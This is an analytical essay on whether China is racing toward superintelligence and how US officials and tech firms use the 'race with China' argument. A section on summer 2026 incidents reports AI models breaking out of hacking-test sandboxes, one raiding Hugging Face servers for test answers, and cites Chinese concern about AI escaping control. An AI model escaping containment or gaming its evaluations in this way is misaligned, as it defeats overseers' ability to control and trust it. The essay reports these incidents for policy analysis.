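In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI developers have not gone silent in this way. *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, lists three leading models with open weights: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

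*China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presents Kimi K3's release as part of China's contribution to the world. Developers abroad have adopted Chinese models. In September 2026, Chinese firms made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among competing models.

A government that expected its best model to lead to a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let the Pentagon download it. But companies that are behind also have reasons to release their models openly. Free models attract users who would not pay full price for a second-best product, and a company can release this year's model while keeping next year's private. If Chinese laboratories took the lead and kept releasing their best models, that would be much stronger evidence that the government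 does not expect such an advantage.

The Chinese government is more guarded about the people who build the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to use in bargaining, as they believed it had done in 2018 when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

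This is evidence that officials consider AI researchers a strategic asset. It is weaker evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence first, since China also restricts foreign travel by many civil servants, managers of state companies and schoolteachers. It could also have adopted much the same policy only to keep its engineers from emigrating to California.

### Urgency at the top

In his published speeches on AI, Xi Jinping presses officials to adopt it and to stop depending on foreign suppliers, but he sets no date for AGI or superintelligence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, repeated in People's Daily his comparisons of AI to steam engines and electricity.

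Official Chinese use of the term "superintelligence" is weak evidence that China is trying to build it. In September 2026 Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A search of official statements for the term would now find this reply, but it shows only diplomatic courtesy.

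Xi may be more excited about AI than these comparisons suggest. The introduction to an English translation of an essay by Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts the "messianic" American pursuit of superintelligence with Chinese pragmatism, but says Xi's belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems is no less messianic. A leader can rush to put AI into hospitals and factories without racing to build superintelligence, and that rush would produce waste and idle data centres, both of which China has.

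### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

The best-known argument that China is not racing is "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter by Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the US and China are rivals in AI. The "fiction" is the story that both are racing toward a decisive strategic advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI could one day give the leader a lasting advantage. He objects to the claim that China's government is acting on this idea.

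Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most influential policy advisers in China think today's methods are a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they would want it. The leaders do want to move the economy away from cheap exports, and after Chinese models caught up with Western ones on some measures in 2024, the government responded by promoting AI adoption harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a real race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

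Some of this is out of date, because their article dates from 2025, before Chinese executives began to talk about machines that improve themselves. But Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They are concerned that American policy could lead China to join such a race.

### Diffusion, efficiency and robots

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that China's leaders ask what the technology can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. They asked the same about the internet, and the AI Plus plan closely resembles the Internet Plus plan of 2015. On this account, their goal is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, rather than winning a race to superintelligence. A model good enough to inspect car parts is then worth more today than a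 slightly more capable one that nobody has installed.

Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most. But he says they look at new evidence about it without already assuming that AGI is close, whereas Americans take every solved mathematics problem or safety incident as a sign of how close it is.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that while American firms spend heavily on data centres, Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Efficiency means getting the same performance from fewer chips, and physical integration means putting AI into cars, drones and robots. Chan attributes this focus partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the constraints the industry faces.

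The term 通用人工智能 adds to the confusion because it can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. According to Transformer, it is less dramatic than its English counterpart and suggests broad usefulness. A provincial official who promises to support it may have in mind a model that can serve both a hospital and a tax office. Some Chinese scientists distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, interviewed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human level. He thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with thoughts that people could not follow and would find harder to control.

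So a Chinese writer can be enthusiastic about AGI and alarmed by superintelligence without contradiction, whereas many Americans expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI.

### What the founders want

The heads of the leading Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and the ambiguity of the Chinese term does not explain their statements away. DeepSeek uses the English letters "AGI" for its goal. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026 showed its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to be devoted to building AGI. The transcript is better evidence than a public speech, though a founder asking investors for money also has reasons to sound ambitious. Zhipu's leaders have said for years that they aim to build AGI, and Moonshot says its goals are AGI and global expansion.

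Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who also runs its cloud and AI business, called AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025. That September he described AGI as a stage on the way to artificial superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) points to an NBC News report that treated his embrace of superintelligence as a challenge to the common view that China is interested only in practical applications.

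In 2026, discussion in China turned to recursive self-improvement, the cycle in which AI builds better AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed forum, with major policymakers present, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that her team could already see a practical path to it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post on the Chinese debate, reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

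Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and AI self-improvement more than most people think, and called himself an outlier for saying so. He also said that these firms see themselves as fast followers, which expect American laboratories to do the hard work on security and on making AI do what its developers intend, and hope to copy the results. A company with that plan is serious about building AGI but isn't trying to build it first. The plan would fail if self-improvement let the leader pull ahead faster than a follower could catch up by copying, and a company that believed this would have to start racing or give up.

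Zhu Songchun, who wanted a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme for AGI, doubts that larger language models will get there. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both think true AGI must act in the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds this view widespread among Chinese scientists, who tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from their surroundings. Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden intelligence explosion inside a data centre. If the Chinese scientists were right, China's factories would give it a good chance of reaching AGI first, and its low spending on data centres would be much weaker evidence about its intentions.

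All this gives jacquesthibs the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This fits most of what their leaders say, with Wu as the clearest exception.

### Training on American models

American officials have a different reason to doubt that China is content to follow its own path. They accuse Chinese companies of distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and companies routinely do it with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

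On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). China called the American accusations of AI theft groundless. China Daily's editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (August 2026) had already accused the Americans of distilling Chinese models while blaming China.

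Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying, which the developers have an interest in denying.

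If the accusations are true, the companies want strong models badly enough to break their suppliers' rules. But a model trained on another's answers mostly learns what the other can already do, so distillation can help a company catch up but is an unpromising way to overtake. It could still save scarce chips for original research, which would help a company that meant to lead later.

### Choice or shortage?

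The most serious objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis is that China may be restrained only because it lacks chips. Chinese leaders may sincerely prefer their current approach, but they could change their minds if they had more chips.

Chinese texts give this objection some support. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Party journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Yang then argues that foreign restrictions, combined with demand from Chinese industry, can free the country from the West's "aesthetics of violence" (暴力美学), meaning the piling up of computing power and electricity, and push it toward a path that suits it better. In this argument, the preference for a different path follows from the shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly argues that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories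 to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less capital.

China's behaviour before the chip shortage also supports the objection. In June 2021, more than a year before the main American export controls, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The academy had state backing, and its researchers were willing to build very large models while they could buy the hardware. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

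The government's conduct is harder to explain by a chip shortage. It has not concentrated China's chips in one or two laboratories, as it once concentrated scarce steel and scientists on building the bomb, and it has not welcomed Nvidia's H200 chips. It has also worried in public about overspending on data centres. A government determined to build the most capable model would normally concentrate scarce resources on it, so China's choice not to do so suggests that this is not its first priority.

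Chinese companies are therefore probably holding back mostly because they lack chips, while the state is probably doing so in good part by choice. This restraint is less secure than the diffusion account implies. If Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips in large numbers, Alibaba and DeepSeek would very likely use them to train much larger models, even if the five-year plan still emphasised using AI in places like hospitals. Qian warns that if the US imagines AGI in terms of the chips it already has, and China in terms of its factories, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

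### After the hacking incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they got out through a security flaw and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, compares them to a pupil who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

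Zhong accepts that loss of control is no longer science fiction, and partly blames America's market-led approach, which he says gives little attention to safety. But he insists that refusing to develop AI is not the answer. He wants governance to move faster alongside development.

In August, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also got around the barriers of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. In September, a small team in California said it had used AI to write a worm, or self-spreading program, that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, the app much of China uses for messages and payments.

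These events seem to have made AI a higher priority for Beijing. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that Beijing regards AI as a general-purpose technology and not "a 'god-in-a-box'", but that recent leaps in ability and incidents acting as "warning shots" had made it more pressing. Kevin Xu, an investor, thought the effect of unsupervised AI agents on cybersecurity would rank very high among the government's concerns.

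Chinese officials were worried about losing control of AI before the incidents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this worry to a September 2024 safety framework prepared under the internet regulator's guidance. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. A version from a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, regulators told developers of AI agents that they must be able to detect and block improper behaviour. VandeHei's remark that China doesn't get worked up about rogue AI was therefore too strong even in September.

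The language became sharper on November 16, when Qiushi itself warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing down. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", although China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

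Fear of this kind could lead Beijing either to hold back or to compete. An official who believes that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control has a strong reason not to build one. But when Chen Yixin wrote about the danger in September, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. An official who fears American hacking models may conclude that China needs equally good ones. Hugging Face found a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, more useful for investigating the July break-in than the more tightly restricted American models, which helps Chinese developers argue that strong open models are a defence.

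Calls to slow AI development also meet a good deal of suspicion in China. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, Global Times dismissed the call as a "Cold War" tactic. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries that others will use "security" as a tool to hold back its technology. The government's visible response so far has been more rules, more monitoring and talks with Washington. There is no public sign that it has begun to pool chips or fund a national superintelligence project since the summer, though such a change might take longer than a few months to show.

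### Three claims that people merge

People who say that China is in the race often conflate three claims, and they tend to use evidence for the first to support the third.

The mildest claim is that China wants strong AI. Hardly anyone who studies the subject denies it. This alone is enough to explain the chip funds, the PLA's purchases and AI Plus, and the same motive would explain similar behaviour by France or India if they could afford it.

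China wants to lead in AI. The government has said so since 2017, and Chinese companies want to lead too. But a country can lead in robots, adoption or the number of foreign developers who use its models while remaining second in raw capability, and China already leads in some of these areas. At the frontier, its companies mostly behave as followers. The United States should expect China to keep competing there with whatever chips it can get.

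The stronger claim, that China seeks a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence, requires its leaders to believe that superintelligence is within reach, that it would let them overpower a nuclear-armed rival, and that they could control it. According to Amadori and colleagues, confidence in control separates people who expect the winner to dominate the world from people who expect the winner to lose control along with everyone else. Recent articles in the Party's own journal seem closer to the second group's view of control. Sheehan doubts that there is a threshold beyond which superintelligence would give China such an advantage, and says that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept.

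No public document, budget or deployment of chips shows the Chinese government pursuing this third goal. Secret work is possible, but a project big enough to beat the American companies would need a large share of the country's best chips and researchers, and their disappearance from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would be hard to miss. Sheehan nonetheless thinks the two countries' laboratories are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Such a dilemma can arise even if neither government is trying to rule the world.

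## How do American officials and companies use the argument?

American officials make the survival argument much more openly than Chinese officials do, but seldom state all of it. In a typical speech or report, they say that China is catching up, or that America must win, and leave the audience to supply the other premises.

### Official texts from 2021 to 2026

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In its 2021 report, quoted by Transformer, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Here the commission made an assumption about China's intentions and abilities, but did not go as far as saying that AI decides whether a state survives. It wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties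 between the Pentagon and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. A government could do all of this in response to any strong military rival, without believing that AI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation makes sense only if AGI is within reach and being first brings a lasting advantage, which is the extreme version of the claim that AI is decisive.

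The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in ...". It names dominance explicitly, whereas foreign readers have argued for years about whether China's 2017 plan implied a wish for it. The American plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

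In November 2025 Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, which has the Department of Energy combine its laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI to speed up scientific research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the programme covers many fields of science and has no single product like the bomb. It relies on the more modest premise that AI strengthens a country by improving its research. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 is also closer to an economic argument, since it aims for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI and other fields. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is closer to the "at almost any cost" position, because it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

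Some politicians also argue that China would use a lead in AI to subdue the United States. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said in March 2026 that if the Chinese won the AI race, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to *Sen. Banks on AI* (2026), an article on his website. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026) reports that in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest.

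Democrats have made gentler versions of the same argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a recurring belief, which it calls AI nationalism, that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests by doing their work. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". He was concerned for the political system, as Chen Yixin was for the Party's rule, though the two systems are very different.

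### Trump in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the AI industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

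For years, companies had warned the government that regulating AI would help China. Trump then cited China as a reason to reject a slowdown that the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies called the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving.

"Whoever wins AI wins" treats AI as a race with a single winner, although most of the contests with China have no single winner. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the more limited claim that losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat", and he accepted the need for "some guardrails".

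Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. On 26 September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump told reporters the same day that he would not put "brakes" on AI and would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese efforts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Within a week he had announced a voluntary AI accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, but he still rejected calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

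The channel and the refusal are compatible, since two governments can warn each other about accidents without sharing research. Trump's reasoning about the lead is harder to follow. He said America was ahead "by a lot" and treated this as a further reason not to slow down. But if a small lead means America must not slow down, a large one should give it some room to slow down. His reasoning implies that America should race whatever the size of its lead. To avoid that conclusion, he would have to say how large a lead is enough, which he has not done.

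Trump also overstated the American lead over China when he made the same claim in January. Experts put the lead at a few months, and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated the claim half true. American models have since pulled further ahead on some tests, and the claim is easier to defend for chips than for models.

### Aschenbrenner's path to military dominance

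None of these statements explains how a lead in AI would give one country power over another that has nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to explain it in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in the race to AGI, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". His argument runs as follows:

1. AI learns to do AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. The leading country then has the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones.
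2. They work on weapons, and the country goes through a century of military progress in less than a decade.
3. AI also solves robotics. Robots do all the work in factories, the economy grows by tens of percent a year, and the country can build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
4. The country becomes able to disarm a nuclear rival. Its sensors find submarines and mobile launchers, drones the size of mice sabotage weapons, and interceptors stop whatever the rival manages to fire.
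5. A lead of one to three years is therefore decisive. If AI improves fast enough, a lead of a few months might be.

Aschenbrenner argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike technology, and his main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

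If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. But the average American lead over Chinese models since 2023 has been seven months, which would be worth only about six years, and large armies regularly fight with equipment much older than that. If AI made research ten times faster but testing, manufacturing and training only three times faster, even a two-year lead would give the army only about six years' advantage.

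Aschenbrenner therefore needs another reason why a lead of months would be decisive. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking them, or threaten its leaders with small drones. He qualifies this with "perhaps", and it's one of the least supported parts of the argument.

The economic step has a similar problem. Suppose two countries start with equal economies growing at 5% a year. The leader's growth jumps to 30%, and its rival makes the same jump two years later. By then the leader's economy is about 53% larger, and it keeps that lead as long as both grow at 30%. That is a big advantage, but it would not make a nuclear power helpless. The lead becomes permanent dominance only if the first country uses those two years to stop the second from following.

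It would have to do so against a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. At that rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through, and they could destroy three cities. He expects superintelligence to do much better than 99%, which may be possible, but Fearon's objections to a disarming strike still apply in full.

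The claim about China is a forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he did not think the Chinese Communist Party was racing yet. He expected China to compete by building faster and stealing American research. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip already gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

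He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, but so far China has plenty of electricity and too few chips. His prediction about copying has been more accurate, if American accusations of distillation are true. But he was mainly worried about theft of secret algorithms or of the models themselves, which would help China much more than distillation does.

Aschenbrenner admits that unknown "frictions" could slow the technology down, that Beijing might regulate AI heavily because it threatens the Party, and that he does not know the Party's intentions. He also warns that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres before it was too late. He proposes offering China a deal once America is clearly going to win, including a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would be most tempted to attack before then,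 while it still had a chance of stopping America, and his plan does little to prevent an attack in that period.

### One premise, opposite policies on chips

The Biden administration responded to the competition by trying to keep advanced chips out of China, starting with broad export controls in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the restrictions grew from measures against particular firms into limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support.

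According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared. They were that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. In an Axios account that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, senior Biden officials said privately that every decision they made was meant to stop China from getting ahead in AI. The first export controls came a month before ChatGPT, so its release cannot explain them, but some of the people behind them had been thinking about very powerful AI for years. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission and the White House.

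Trump's advisers still saw AI as a race with China, but they changed what winning meant. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A technology stack is the full set of products that AI needs, from chips and data centres to models. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. On this view, refusing to sell chips to China gives up customers and encourages Chinese companies to make their own. By September 2025 the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

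AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* helps explain the disagreement by distinguishing military from economic victory. A country preparing to fight a war with AI weapons would guard its best systems closely, while one seeking economic supremacy would act more as if it were competing for oil.

| | Containment | Technology exports |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | having the most powerful AI first | having the world depend on American products |
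| Advanced chips | keep them from China | sell some to China and many to other countries |
| Belief about AGI | it may be close and decisive | it is distant, or there is no decisive moment |
| Main danger of the policy | China builds its own chip industry sooner | China trains better models sooner |

The claim that America must win can support either selling chips to China or restricting those sales, so an official cannot use it alone to decide whether to approve a particular sale. The choice depends on how soon decisive AI might arrive and how quickly China could replace American chips. An official who expects superintelligence in three years should worry about the chips China can buy now, while one who expects it in 20 years should worry more about China's own chip industry.

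Trump's statements in September 2026 fit the older policy better than his own. He had begun to call the technology "super intelligence" and said that whoever won it would win, while his administration was allowing sales of fairly advanced chips to China. He may think the sales are too small to affect the lead, or he may use "winning" for both kinds of victory without choosing between them.

Commercial interests also help to explain the change. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology businesses had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for customers abroad. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the common assumption in Washington that America can "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier research. For instance, the export policy depends on other governments giving up some of their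 sovereignty to get American technology, and the consultancy doubts that they will readily do so.

### How technology companies have used the race

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the history of how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to get what they want from government. It draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions and white papers, and compares what each speaker said about China with what that speaker requested. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published an article based on the study.

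The earliest prominent case is from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. He said if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Defence companies used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang published a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War".

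OpenAI has used the argument since 2017, when, according to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, there is still no public sign of such a project. In its 2025 submission to the government for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

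Venture capitalists and lobbying groups have cited competition with China to oppose particular laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Leading the Future, a campaign fund that the firm launched in 2025 with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China.

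These cases show that companies use the argument when it suits them and attach it to very different requests. They are weaker evidence of how much it has changed policy. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, but it might have grown without the lobbying. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he publicly objected that it covered models based on their size rather than how risky their use was. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with supporters again citing China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

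Ó hÉigeartaigh has also made a stronger claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The study's cases are stronger evidence that these actors promoted the story than that they constructed it. Transformer itself traces American fears to China's 2017 plan, which referred to a first-mover advantage and a world-leading position. American companies and analysts turned a broad plan to lead in AI into a race to superintelligence, but they started from real Chinese statements.

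A review by He and Heeks (2025) of writing about an "AI cold war" reached a compatible conclusion. It found that the main force behind this story was securitisation, in which politicians and experts come to treat an ordinary political question as a matter of security. The critics they reviewed thought the story exaggerated China's abilities and benefited technology firms and defence contractors. Securitisation can also start outside industry. A general may sincerely fear Chinese drones, and an American drone maker will have a commercial reason to repeat the general's warning.

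The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and Georgetown's CSET. The article names both among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy.

### Does the security argument block regulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country in the AI race should give up safety rules because speed matters more to its security. Vice-President J.D. Vance came close to this view at a summit in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The next month, OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

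Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are racing and asks whether deregulation would make them safer. Deregulation would do so only if three assumptions hold.

Abiri doubts that a lead gained by deregulating would last, because AI spreads quickly, and notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The gap has since widened on harder tests, so that figure is now weak evidence. The lag in months is a more useful measure. A rule's effect on that lag depends heavily on whether it delays finished models or slows the research. If a safety test delayed every American model by a month, a lead of seven months would fall to six and stay there. But if a rule slowed American progress by 10%, the same seven-month lead would shrink by more than a month every year and be gone in about six years.

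Abiri disputes the claim that rules slow companies down a lot, replying that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri also writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which is an exaggeration, because both carmakers also needed cheap batteries and a great deal of public support. Abiri cites a more believable finding from a review of research on environmental rules, which found that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. China also provides some evidence that rules don't slow companies much. It requires companies to register public chatbots and control the chatbots' output, yet its developers have stayed within about a year of the American ones.

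People who want to race argue that moving faster makes the country safer overall. Abiri argues the opposite. In the near term, Abiri warns, weak rules leave a country open to cyber-attacks and AI-generated propaganda. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term companies might release systems that nobody can control. Some rules would help the United States whatever China did. For example, requiring American laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder for a terrorist in America to obtain a dangerous virus. The best reply to Abiri from people who want to race is that American rules could not stop a Chinese company from losing control of its own model.

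The security argument tends to defeat rules that constrain American developers, but it also strengthens support for restrictions on foreign customers, such as export controls, which were created out of fear of China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a critical account of the politics, describes official documents that cleared the way for the industry to build more while restricting the sale of leading chips to China.

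### When an interested speaker is right

Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay. Transformer reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. These investments give him a reason to want his argument to spread, but they are also the obvious ones for someone who believes it, and the argument may be correct even if he profits from it.

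Warnings from people who would benefit from them have sometimes been wrong. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach America. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. The Air Force's interest was a good reason to check the estimate, but it took the photographs to show that the estimate was wrong.

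We can test some company claims in the same way. Wang's statement that China spent three times as much on AI as America did could only have been true of government or military money, because private investment was far higher in the United States. Intelligence officials could look for the Chinese AGI project that Altman claimed existed. "America must win" is harder to test because it contains no specific prediction.

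Some advocates have also supported limits on their own business. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, wants American technology to spread around the world, and her company earns money selling chips to China. But she said at an Axios event that AMD's most advanced chips "should be export controlled". Her statement is better evidence that she takes the danger seriously than it would be if she didn't sell chips.

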